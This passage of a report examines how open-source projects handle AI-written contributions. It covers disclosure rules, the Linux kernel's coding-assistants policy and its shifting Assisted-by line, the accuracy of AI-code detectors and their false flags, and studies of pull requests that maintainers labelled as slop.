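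Supporters of disclosure reply that it tells reviewers where to look. Blender's proposal argues similarly that reviewers should know whether they are working with a human so they can decide where to spend their effort. How well this helps reviewers choose among pull requests depends on who discloses. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests, 60 human-written and 40 containing AI code. Six of the human-written ones and eight of those with AI code have a serious fault, and half of the AI users disclose.

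| Who discloses | Faults in the 20 disclosed | Faults in the 80 others |
|---|---|---|
| AI users of average care | 4 (20%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| The more careful AI users | 1 (5%) | 13 (16.25%) |

In the first row, giving disclosed pull requests extra review is worthwhile, although most of the faults will still be found elsewhere. In the second row, disclosed pull requests are the safest, and extra scrutiny of them takes time away from riskier ones. Neither Kraishan nor Xiao and colleagues compared disclosed AI code with hidden AI code, so their work doesn't show which row is closer to the truth. But as with Zig's ban, the people who follow the rule are probably more careful than average. That makes the second row a real possibility, so the absence of a disclosure isn't necessarily a good sign.

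The reply is much stronger within a single pull request. If a contributor says that a model wrote the function that reads the file header, the reviewer can read that function first and ask about it, even if many other people hide their AI use. This gives projects a good reason to ask which parts AI wrote, not just whether the contributor used it.

Disclosure does less to relieve general suspicion. PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* reported in February 2026 that Verschelde said maintainers had to second-guess every pull request from new contributors. A newcomer who used no AI has nothing to disclose, so they look the same as one who is hiding AI use.

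Maintainers can spread part of the burden by asking all contributors how they tested their changes. Godot's July guidelines already listed testing and its results as part of a thorough description for any pull request. Contributors who conceal their AI use have to answer the question too, so those who disclose it do no extra work. The worst damage at RPCS3 came from changes that nobody had tried on a Mac. For a project like that, a truthful answer about testing would be more useful than knowing who wrote the code.

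## Accepting AI code with a responsible human: the Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accept AI code if a named person has reviewed all of it and takes responsibility for it. For most of 2026 they also asked contributors to record AI use in an Assisted-by line. Many contributors left the line out, and by November the developers had stopped asking for it, but the person who signs still had all the same duties.

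### From rival proposals to a written policy

The policy's main author, Sasha Levin, was already using language models for kernel work when the debate began. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports on a talk Levin gave about this work in June 2025. A month later, Levin posted *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (2025), which contained settings for AI tools and a set of rules. Under these rules, AI assistants would have identified themselves in a Co-developed-by line, which kernel developers normally use for a human co-author.

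David Alan Gilbert proposed a different label, Generated-by, in *Tool disclosure tag* (2025). Some developers who replied opposed any permanent label. One asked, "What automation/tracking is going to key off of it?" These developers wanted contributors to explain their use of AI in the part of the patch email that maintainers do not save. Kernel developers returned to that idea fifteen months later.

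There was little urgency when Corbet (2025) described the discussions that August in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. No flood of vibe-coded patches had reached the kernel's memory-management code.

Levin raised the subject again in late 2025 at the Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of senior kernel developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed that a human must take responsibility for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, doubted that disclosure needed its own label and thought the ordinary commit message text would be enough.

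Levin first drafted a short section for the kernel's README, in *README: add AI Coding Assistants section*. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and edits LWN, suggested a separate file. Levin's commit creating that file, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, has an author date of 23 December 2025. The commit also added a notice to the README telling any "LLM or AI-powered coding assistant" to read the new file, coding-assistants.rst, before contributing. An agent that reads the README can therefore find the rules even if its user doesn't know about them.

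The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* shows that Torvalds merged the policy file into the main source code on 10 February 2026, with other documentation updates from Corbet. On 30 March, Corbet wrote in *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* that "We now require disclosure". He wanted to mention the requirement in the main guide to submitting patches, hoping that a few more contributors would see it there. Press reports often date the policy to April 2026, when Linux 7.0 became the first release to include the file.

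Levin's file leaves out one of the summit's conclusions. The file does not rule out a patch that a model wrote entirely, as long as a person has reviewed it.

### What the policy requires

The first version of *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, is about a page long and begins with licensing. All code must be compatible with the kernel's licence, "GPL-2.0-only". The "only" excludes later versions of the GPL, so code that a model had copied from a GPL version 3 project could not stay in the kernel. Contributors must also use the right SPDX identifier, a standard label that states a file's licence. The policy gives no method for finding out whether a model copied something, so contributors are left with the uncertainty that led NetBSD and QEMU to ban AI code.

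The next rule is that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can certify the DCO. The person submitting the patch has four duties:

- to review all the AI-generated code
- to make sure that it meets the licensing requirements
- to add their own Signed-off-by line
- to take full responsibility for the contribution

The first duty goes further than the DCO, because someone can truthfully certify the origin of code they have barely read.

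Maintainers can see whether a patch has a Signed-off-by line, but not who added it. Git, the program that records changes to the kernel, can add the line automatically using the name in the user's settings, so an AI agent running Git can produce the same line as a person who has studied every change.

The last clause concerned disclosure, and its wording was weaker. Contributions "should" include a line in this format:

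`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The optional tools at the end were specialised analysis programs, such as coccinelle, which finds and rewrites patterns in C code. Contributors were not supposed to list basic tools such as compilers and editors. In March 2026, Levin's *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag* extended the script that checks patches for common mistakes so that it recognised the format.

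The clause set no threshold for AI use. In a March discussion, *How should we handle using AI for reviewing commits?*, one developer described a commit that contained no AI code. The developer had quoted some concerns from a model's output in the commit message. Contributors were expected to include the line whenever "AI tools contribute to kernel development", which could cover this case, but the developer saw a big difference between using a model to find a possible problem and using one to write new code.

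### An invented patch

Suppose a contributor asks a coding agent to look for memory leaks in a network driver. The agent finds a function that reserves memory for incoming data and doesn't release it if a later step fails, and it writes a six-line fix. The contributor reads the fix, notices that it would release the memory twice in another situation, and corrects it. They check that the new lines are specific to this driver and not a standard routine that the model may have copied. Then they make the later step fail on purpose to test the fix, and sign the commit. In spring 2026 the message could have looked like this:

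```
net: examplenic: release receive buffer when setup fails

examplenic_open() allocates a receive buffer before it requests an
interrupt. If the request fails, the function returns without
releasing the buffer.

Release the buffer in that case. I made the request fail 100 times.
Free memory fell each time before this change and stayed level
after it.

Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("net: examplenic: add new driver")
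Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-2 coccinelle
Signed-off-by: Ada Example <ada@example.org>
```

The Fixes line identifies the commit that introduced the bug. Ada Example emails the patch to the driver's maintainer, who adds a second Signed-off-by line when accepting it. The policy itself also has two signatures, because Corbet added his when he accepted Levin's commit.

Neither signature shows how carefully anyone read the code. If Ada had skipped the review and signed the agent's first attempt, the last three lines would be the same. The maintainer can check only the paragraph about testing.

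### Rules for AI-assisted bug hunting

By 7 September 2026 the Linux kernel documentation also contained a nine-step procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant must:

1. Read all the process documents in full, without relying on a keyword search.
2. Note which commit it is examining and locate the bug.
3. Try to write a reproducer, which triggers the bug on demand, unless the bug is trivial. If the bug turns out not to be real, stop.
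4. Write a fix.
5. Build and test the fix, and try another if it doesn't work.
6. Commit the fix with a detailed explanation, but don't sign it.
7. Find the right maintainers and mailing lists.
8. List anything it could not build, test or reproduce.
9. Work out whether the bug is a security vulnerability, then give the result to the human for review. The assistant "must never send anything itself".

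The document explains that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. It requires the fix on the grounds that, with very rare exceptions, an assistant that can find a bug can also fix it.

These instructions have no effect on an agent that never reads them. But even without knowing whether AI was involved, maintainers can see whether a report comes with a reproducer and a working fix, and according to the procedure, they may ignore a report without a reproducer.

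AI-assisted bug hunting had both helped and burdened maintainers by November. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that developers of BPF, which runs small programs safely inside the kernel, saw more AI-written fixes than bug reports. The procedure aims for this result, but better models could have produced it without any procedure. *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels and many drivers, removed vme_user, a driver for an old type of hardware connection, from a test version of Linux 7.4. He removed it because nobody used it and AI kept generating useless bug reports about it, an option maintainers don't have for code that people need.

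### How the Assisted-by line changed

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, who maintains core file-system code, proposed shortening the disclosure line to "Assisted-by: LLM". In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) complained that the kernel's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform for a bunch of AI companies", and saw no use for the model names. Brauner would have preferred to end disclosure altogether because few people outside the core contributors bothered with it, but thought reviewers would still know from the shorter line to be careful.

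Corbet replied with two reasons for recording the model. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether either reason would ever matter. In a message that Carvalho Chehab quotes, Theodore Ts'o raised the practical problem that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public.

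The next day Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement completely. He argued, as Pinchart quotes him, that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Kroah-Hartman objected in the discussion that followed. He did not care which model a contributor named, but he wanted to know when AI was involved so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he already found the disclosure useful. If he suspected that someone had left it out, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them".

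Corbet hesitated to apply Brauner's patch without a consensus. On 22 July, in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, he asked for the opinion of the Technical Advisory Board, the elected group where the policy had originated. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter form would stop this. Removing the lines kept contributors' disclosures out of the kernel's history.

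Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's development infrastructure, suggested recording what the AI did, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", but did not ask for this to go into Brauner's patch. The copy of the policy from 7 September has only the plain "LLM" form, so Brauner's change was in the policy by then. The new form leaves out the names of the agent and the model, so it doesn't support either of the searches Corbet had described.

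On 9 October Levin, who had written the original rule, proposed removing the shorter line. According to Linuxiac, Levin argued that maintainers could not rely on the line because many contributors did not know about it and others deliberately left it out. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. The change was still unmerged in mid-October, but the Linux kernel documentation of 5 November has no section on attribution, and step 6 of the bug procedure no longer mentions the line.

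For the invented patch, the three versions of the policy have these effects:

| Version of the policy | How Ada discloses AI use | What a later search of the commits finds |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | `Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-2 coccinelle` | The agent, the model and the analysis tool |
| September 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle` | A language model and the analysis tool |
| November 2026 | A note in the email, outside the commit message | Nothing about AI |

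The kernel's policy still links to a companion document on generated content, which Levin's proposal did not change. Pinchart had pointed out in July that this document calls for disclosure. Maintainers also still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch, according to the LWN report that LPAR quotes. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates the change.

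Levin's argument is strongest against drawing conclusions from a missing line. When the line is present, the reviewer still knows that AI was involved, which was all Kroah-Hartman had asked for in July. A note in the email serves that purpose just as well and has room for more detail. But it is a poor replacement for a permanent record, because anyone looking for AI code in the mailing-list archives would have to match each email to a commit.

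### Whether the kernel is "vibe coded"

The Lunduke Journal, a Linux news outlet, has described the kernel as becoming "vibe coded". Strictly, vibe coding means accepting a model's output without reading it, so AI use alone does not make the description true.

The policy forbids vibe coding, since a person must review all AI-generated code before signing. Masiero reports in *Linus Torvalds becomes a Python Vibe Coder* that Torvalds also rejected vibe coding for the kernel, though he had Google's Antigravity write part of a hobby program for guitar effects. Some contributors may still break the rule.

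The number of Assisted-by lines did rise quickly:

| Kernel version | Commits counted | Commits with an Assisted-by line |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | The full release | 31 |
| 7.1 | More than 12,000 waiting to go in | 105 (under 1%) |
| 7.2 | The first test version | 706 (about 5%) |
| 7.3 | 18,533, up to the seventh test version | About 1,850 (10%) |

The first two counts come from LWN, the third from Corbet's July message, and the last from Levin's proposal as reported by Linuxiac. The counts cover different stages of development, and the figure for 7.1 is not a final total.

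Part of the increase must come from more people knowing about the rule. Torvalds had merged it only two months before Linux 7.0 came out, and the main guide for contributors did not mention it when Corbet proposed an addition at the end of March. LWN was already noting that many people left the line out when they should have added it. Maintainers will also have removed some disclosures.

Actual AI use could be much higher than 10%. If only half of the commits made with AI in Linux 7.3 had the disclosure line, the true share would be 20%, and if a quarter did, it would be 40%. Nobody knows the disclosure rate, so the count gives only a rough minimum. There was also no agreement on what the line covered, so it could mean that a model wrote a whole driver or that it pointed out one mistake.

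These numbers don't show how carefully anyone reviewed a commit, with or without the Assisted-by line. People who add the line have shown that they know the rules, so vibe-coded patches are probably more common among the commits without it. In September Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the Assisted-by lines could help determine whether he was right. They could show how much of the extra code came from contributors who disclosed AI use, but not whether those contributors understood it.

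There is some evidence of careless use. Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, posted on social.kernel.org that the AI abuse he had feared was now happening, and linked to a mailing-list exchange. Others who read the exchange thought the contributor was an AI agent or relied heavily on one, partly because of the stock replies about understanding the reviewers' concerns. The reviewers had noticed the problem in this case, though.

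The evidence supports a narrower claim than The Lunduke Journal's. A growing share of kernel commits involves AI, and some people send patches they do not understand. Neither the policy nor the counts show that maintainers routinely merge code that nobody has read, though the counts cannot rule it out. Without the Assisted-by line, even these rough counts will not continue beyond 2026.

### Torvalds and the maintainers who disagree

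Torvalds regards AI as one more tool. When some developers objected in July 2026 to Sashiko, a system that uses AI to review patches, he answered that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that AI is clearly useful (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). According to Posch, by August Jakub Kicinski had secured a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's models and was running several leading models on each patch to filter out reports of nonexistent problems.

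Torvalds was blunter in October, when he rejected "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". He sarcastically suggested that the kernel also ban compilers and make developers prove their understanding by writing assembly code, the low-level instructions compilers normally generate.

The comparison is imperfect because models are less reliable than compilers. Developers rarely need to read the assembly code a compiler produces, but the kernel's own policy makes contributors review everything a model writes. His underlying point still holds, though. A maintainer wants to know whether the contributor understands the change, and knowing whether they used AI doesn't settle that. A rule about tools would also be as hard to enforce as Bevy's ban was. Vlastimil Babka, who also works on memory management, wrote in the July discussion that some contributors there had probably denied using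 AI when confronted, though nobody could prove it.

By October Torvalds had also used AI himself. LPAR quotes LWN as reporting that he spent about six months setting up a model on another project before it stopped giving bad answers, and that he still ended every session with a clean-up pass that took a couple of hours. He first used it on the kernel that month, to revise an old patch, and said afterwards that he would not want to work without it. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports a 23-fold speed-up in a synthetic test.

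His experience shows what an expert can get out of AI after months of preparation, but maintainers can learn little from it about patches from strangers who have not prepared. Torvalds seems to accept this, since he also said that it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute and that the kernel project wanted only serious developers, with enough resources to do the work. LPAR objects that contributors will need an employer to pay for their AI. The policy never requires anyone to use AI, so that doesn't follow from it, but people without paid tools may find it harder to keep up with those who have them.

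Laurent Pinchart, who works on camera and video drivers, argues that the kernel needs clear expectations about AI even if some contributors ignore them. In Pinchart's view, most projects have rules they can't fully enforce, and people who want to cooperate follow the rules once they know them. Written expectations also give maintainers grounds to stop trusting someone who turns out to have lied, and give employees a reason to refuse when a manager wants them to submit AI patches they haven't had time to check.

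Stoakes worries more about the people who review the code. When the kernel's developers were drafting their documents on automated tools, he pushed for a clear statement that maintainers could reject AI slop out of hand. In July he argued that newcomers start with no trust, and called the problem existential for open source. This is a weak point in the accountability rule, because a promise to take full responsibility gives little assurance when it comes from a stranger who may disappear after one patch rather than from someone who has maintained a driver for ten years.

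Brauner suggested a compromise in another July message. Some parts of the kernel, such as networking, already have their own documents with extra rules for contributors. The memory-management developers could write one too and ask for as much detail about AI as they liked, while Brauner would not have to chase people for it in the file-system code. Patches that touch both areas would have to follow the stricter rules, and newcomers would have one more document to find before sending their first patch.

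## Whether AI-written code can be recognised

Kernel maintainers who suspected contributors of lying about their use of AI had no way to prove it. Researchers have built software to detect AI-written code, and the best detectors are almost always right about code that resembles their training data. They do much worse on other kinds of code and on files that a person and a model wrote together. They also label some human-written code as AI-written.

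### How detectors work

Many detectors are statistical tests of how predictable a piece of code is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of one), so its output should be predictable to another model. The detector uses a model to calculate how probable each token was, and flags the code if the average passes a threshold. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two refinements in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*. Some tests alter the text slightly and measure how far its probability falls, because it tends to fall further for AI text. Others compare the results from several models. These tests don't need labelled training examples, but someone has to choose the threshold.

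To train a classifier, developers collect human-written files, have language models write counterparts, label both sets and train a network to tell them apart. The network may learn real habits of language models, but it may also learn patterns specific to the collected files, such as which programming exercises they contain.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, combined the two approaches. They made two versions of a small code model, training one further on AI files and the other on human files. Each token then gets a score:

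`score = log(probability in the AI version) − log(probability in the human version)`

If the AI version gives a token a probability of 30% and the human version gives it 10%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, which suggests AI wrote it. A closing bracket that is highly probable under both versions scores close to zero. Subtracting one log probability from the other cancels out much of the predictability that all code shares. The average score determines how the whole file is classified, and another network processes the scores in blocks of lines to find the parts that a model wrote.

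A model's owner could instead build a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, into the model's output. But as Ji and colleagues point out, this depends on the owner, so maintainers could not rely on it unless every owner took part.

### Why code is harder than prose

Text detectors have smaller differences to work with in code than in prose, according to Djire (2026) in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, because a programming language's syntax dictates many of the tokens in a program, whoever writes it, while a writer can express the same thought in many ways. Xu and colleagues tried six tests of predictability on pairs of files, one containing AI code and one written by a human. The tests picked the right file between 47% and 52% of the time on average, no better than chance.

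Many projects also use automatic formatters and naming rules, which remove some of the habits that distinguish one author from another. Erasing the formatting weakened Xu and colleagues' own detector only modestly, far less than removing the comments did. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written files, a basic version of the detector caught 47.1% of the files containing AI code, but only 21.4% after the researchers removed the comments.

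Statistical tests work better on longer passages, and a bug fix may be only a few lines long. When a model adds to a human-written file, it tends to copy the names and layout already there. A detector that gives the whole file one score averages a short AI passage with the human code around it. When a model wrote less than a fifth of a file's lines, Xu and colleagues' detectors correctly distinguished the file from a human-written one only about 65% of the time. AI output that a person has edited is also harder to detect.

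### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Most benchmarks report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged samples that are AI code) with recall (the share of AI code that the detector flags). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for AI code and human code. A perfect score is 1.

Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, collected 1.06 million code samples in seven programming languages, including the output of 43 models. The samples cover general-purpose software, competition problems and research code. Their largest detector, trained on all three, reached an average F1 of 0.99 across languages. When they trained a smaller detector on general-purpose software alone, it scored 0.99 on that kind of code, 0.76 on research code and 0.54 on competition problems. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only 53% of the human-written samples as human-written.

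The labels in the Droid collection are not perfectly reliable either. Some samples labelled as human may contain AI code, because the researchers kept samples from after coding assistants became popular. For the final detector, they dropped the 7% of human samples that an earlier version had classified with the least confidence.

Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, extended this collection to about two million samples, 77 models and nine languages. In the main test, they trained detectors on competition-style code in Python, Java and C++ and tried them on other languages and other kinds of software. The average macro F1 was 0.63 on familiar code, 0.42 on unfamiliar languages and about 0.20 on unfamiliar kinds of code. Labelling the test samples at random would have scored 0.46 overall, higher than any detector they trained. The only samples that every detector got wrong were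 human-written ones mistaken for AI code.

The SemEval-2026 Task 13 competition used a similar design. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), about 457,000 of its 500,000 training samples were in Python, and the final test added five new languages as well as research and production code. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) gives results for three sizes of the same family of models. All three scored at least 0.99 on familiar data, but on the final test the largest scored 0.79 and the smallest 0.45. A maintainer therefore can't tell from a near-perfect published score whether a detector will work on a particular project.

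General-purpose chatbots are not a dependable alternative. Djire gave eight models solutions to 18 programming problems and asked whether a person or an AI had written them. GPT-5-mini did best, with F1 scores for human code of 0.75 to 0.95, but these fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 when the instructions told it to consider the program's wording and purpose first. Two dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, labelled almost everything as AI, which gave them 50% accuracy because half of the samples were AI code.

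Djire concludes that detectors stop working as models change, but the test is weak evidence for that because its AI samples came from older tools such as StarCoder and ChatGPT. GPTSniffer, built to recognise ChatGPT's code, failed even on that, so the type of code may affect detection more than the age of the model does.

### Current models and mixed files

Xu and colleagues' test is more relevant to a maintainer in late 2026. They had GPT-5.6 describe human-written files, then had four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, write new files from the descriptions alone. They also had models rewrite, edit or complete human files. The table gives results for the version of their detector that reads eight-line blocks, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human files.

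| What the model did | Files caught |
|---|---|
| Wrote the whole file from a description | 74.0% |
| The same, using four models absent from the training data | 82.6% |
| Rewrote a human file in full | 65.9% |
| Edited parts of a human file | 30.9% |
| Completed a human file | 25.5% |
| Filled gaps inside a human file | 11.2% |

In this test, AI code was harder to detect when the same file contained human code, but not when it came from an unfamiliar model. The last three rows are closest to ordinary open-source work, where most of the file existed before the contributor changed it. Xu and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a detector would achieve in practice. Without retraining, another version of the detector caught only 14.5% of the AI code in the Droid collection at the same threshold, compared with 94.0% after training on that collection.

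The results on human code are more encouraging. Each version of the detectors flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The rate varied by language, though, and one version flagged 4.3% of the files written in Dart, which is used mainly for mobile apps. The detectors were also much less reliable on shorter passages. They wrongly flagged 9.9% of eight-line blocks and 17.3% of single lines, so a maintainer who used the highlighted lines as evidence would often be citing human work.

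*AICD Bench* also includes mixed code, but much of it is human-written programs that a model rewrote. The best detector labelled 58% of these samples as fully AI-generated and only 2% as human. That confusion would not matter under a total ban, but it would under a rule like Godot's, which allows a little AI help and forbids substantial AI-written code. The same detector also put 23% of human-written samples in one of the AI categories.

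*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested detection on 33,580 real pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 labelled as human. After removing tool names, links and signatures, Ghaleb could separate the two groups with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. In a related test to identify which agent had written a pull request, classification scored 0.89 using only the text and 0.59 using only the code.

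These scores are high because agents have recognisable ways of describing their work. For example, OpenAI's Codex writes very short commit messages, while Claude Code tends to write a summary followed by a bulleted list. But if a person writes the code and asks a model to improve the description, such a detector could mistake them for an agent. Zig's rule forbids that kind of help, though a rule that covers only code would allow it.

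### Detectors applied to real repositories

Researchers have also used detectors to estimate how much open-source code is AI-written. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined five detectors designed for prose and tested the combined detector on about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010 and as many AI-written files. It caught 72.2% of the AI-written files, and 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 29% of the human-written files.

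Wang and colleagues then ran the detector on changes to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories from 2022 to mid-2025. The share of files it flagged ranged from 25% in Java to 45% in TypeScript, and they present these figures as rates of AI adoption. At the error rates measured in the test, the detector would have flagged 29% of the Java files even if people had written all of them, and the TypeScript figure would correspond to a true share of about 39%.

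Even that correction is unreliable, because the error rate evidently depends on the type of file. The detector flagged only 9.65% of configuration and data files, far below 29%. It flagged documentation most often, at 38.64%, but the researchers had left documentation and configuration files out of the human test set, so they could not measure how often it was wrong about them. The flagged share in languages such as C and Java also peaked oddly early, in the third quarter of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had fallen to about 19% by early 2023.

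The numbers measure how many files the detector classified as resembling AI code, so they can't establish how many were AI code, or whether TypeScript developers used AI more than Java developers did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the detector's accuracy and leave the effect of its errors to future work.

Ji and colleagues applied DetectCodeGPT to eight repositories and found that the share of code flagged as AI-written fell between 2021 and 2025. This is hard to believe, because AI tools became far more common over that period. They stress that they had no record of who had actually written the code.

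### How many accusations would be wrong

The number of false accusations depends on both the detector and how much AI code a project receives. In an invented example, a project gets 1,000 pull requests, and its detector catches 80% of those containing AI code and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones.

| Pull requests with AI code | Flagged | Flagged but human-written | AI code missed |
|---|---|---|---|
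| 300 | 275 | 35 (13%) | 60 |
| 100 | 125 | 45 (36%) | 20 |

Suppose a detector flags 80% of pull requests that contain AI code and 5% of those that don't. If 300 of 1,000 pull requests contain AI code, it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 35, so about 13% of its flags are wrong. If only 100 contain AI code, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 45, so 36% of its flags are wrong. Maintainers can't easily tell how far to trust a flag, because they would need to know how many pull requests contain AI code.

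A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more AI code. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pull requests contain AI code, each changes one file, and the AI only filled gaps in human code. At the rates Xu and colleagues measured, the detector would flag about 11 of the 100. It would also flag nine human-written pull requests, so 45% of the flagged pull requests would still be false positives.

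If the project banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban 35 or 45 innocent people in the cases in the table, assuming one pull request per person. Regular contributors would be at particular risk. At a 5% error rate, someone who submitted 20 human-written pull requests would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

False flags on the same person's code probably aren't independent. Someone whose style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly, so waiting for a second flag offers limited protection. A second detector might not help either, since all the detectors in *AICD Bench* misclassified some of the same human samples. A flag can justify a closer look at the code, but it is too weak to justify banning a person, especially in a project where most contributors don't use AI.

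### Traces left by tools

The traces that coding agents leave, such as co-author lines, are much more reliable evidence than a judgement about style. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identifies agents by text that a tool adds to a pull request or comment, such as a link to the tool's website, and by accounts that the tool's vendor controls. It found 2,830,284 pull requests written by agents this way. Searches for this text can produce false matches when somebody quotes an agent's signature, so a maintainer should check where the text appears.

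A genuine trace proves that the contributor used the tool, but not how much of the code it wrote, and a missing trace does not prove that the code was written without AI. GitHub Copilot's agent and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, but Claude Code works through the developer's account. All 458 Claude Code pull requests in Ghaleb's data have its co-author line because they were found by searching for that line, which would have missed any without it. In at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human, the contributor said that an agent had helped. Contributors who leave out the line may not be hiding anything, since the Requests project, for example, tells them to remove AI co-author lines.

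### Bad code and AI code

When people doubted that RPCS3's developers could recognise AI code, the developers replied that nobody could handwrite the kind of slop they had been receiving.

This may well be true of the worst submissions. A long, confident patch that calls functions which don't exist is more likely to come from a model than from a person, who would usually have given up sooner. But this doesn't help anyone recognise AI code that works. Claude Code wrote much of Collina's virtual file system for Node.js, for example, and such a test would not have flagged it. The developers' experience can't show whether they recognise good AI code, because they would have assumed that any they missed was written by a person.

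A reviewer who treats poor quality as proof of AI use will sometimes wrongly accuse beginners of using it. Long before language models existed, beginners sent patches that did not compile or that broke features they had never tried.

Misjudging whether AI wrote a patch does little harm when maintainers are deciding whether to merge it, because they should refuse a broken patch whoever wrote it. But RPCS3's developers also threatened to ban people for submitting undisclosed AI slop. Banning someone for that means accusing them of hiding their use of AI, which poor code alone is not enough to prove.

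## Enforcing a rule without a reliable detector

Maintainers enforce most rules on AI code by closing pull requests, usually without proof that a model wrote them. Often they don't need proof, because they can close a pull request for failing tests regardless of how the contributor wrote it. But if they ban a contributor for hiding AI use, they have to be right that the contributor used AI and hid it.

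### What maintainers do with pull requests they call slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They looked for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam" in labels and titles, because maintainers often rename pull requests they consider slop. The search found 1,959 matches, of which 173 were false, leaving 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

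The earliest contribution labelled "slop" dates from July 2024. Contributors opened 62 of them in January 2026, 342 in May, and almost as many in both June and July, the last months in the data. Part of the rise may come from maintainers adopting the word "slop". The count is a minimum because it excludes projects that close such work without labelling it. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey that found large projects were hit hardest.

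About 42% of the cases came from two repositories. Transformers, Hugging Face's library of machine-learning models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 repositories had four or fewer.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%), and 27 were still open. Half of the unmerged ones closed within about six hours. Most were small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files, so a size limit would have stopped few of them.

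Among contributions that maintainers marked as slop, contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. The sample leaves out AI code that maintainers reviewed and accepted, disclosed or not, so these figures don't measure the disclosure rate for all AI contributions.

Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers and bots had marked or closed each pull request, sometimes for several reasons. These are some of the reasons:

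| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 0 |
| Violation of the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| Changes that made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 0 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 54 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 0 |
| Violation of other contribution guidelines | 88 | 79 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 76 | 0 |
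| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | 0 |
| Failed build | 42 | 0 |
| Signature or message left by an AI tool | 7 | 0 |

The researchers' table lists 439 cases in which maintainers gave no reason. This is the largest category but only about a quarter of the total, although the researchers write that maintainers gave no reason in most cases. The counts for all the categories add up to slightly less than the number of pull requests, so some pull requests have no entry and may also have been closed without a reason. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439. In the other 74 repositories, maintainers gave no reason in about one in ten cases.

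Maintainers pointed to a trace left by an AI tool only seven times. About three-quarters of the reasons they stated concern the patch or the contributor's conduct, and would apply equally to human-written code. Suspicion of AI may still have played a part, because maintainers had marked all of these pull requests as slop. Raskin and colleagues warn that people may prefer to give a respectable reason for a decision they made by intuition.

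### What each countermeasure requires maintainers to know

Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against slop in the policies they studied. The table below gives their counts, with a last column added to show what a maintainer has to find out before using each countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | Count | Share | What the maintainer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | 48.4% | Whether it is poor, or looks AI-written |
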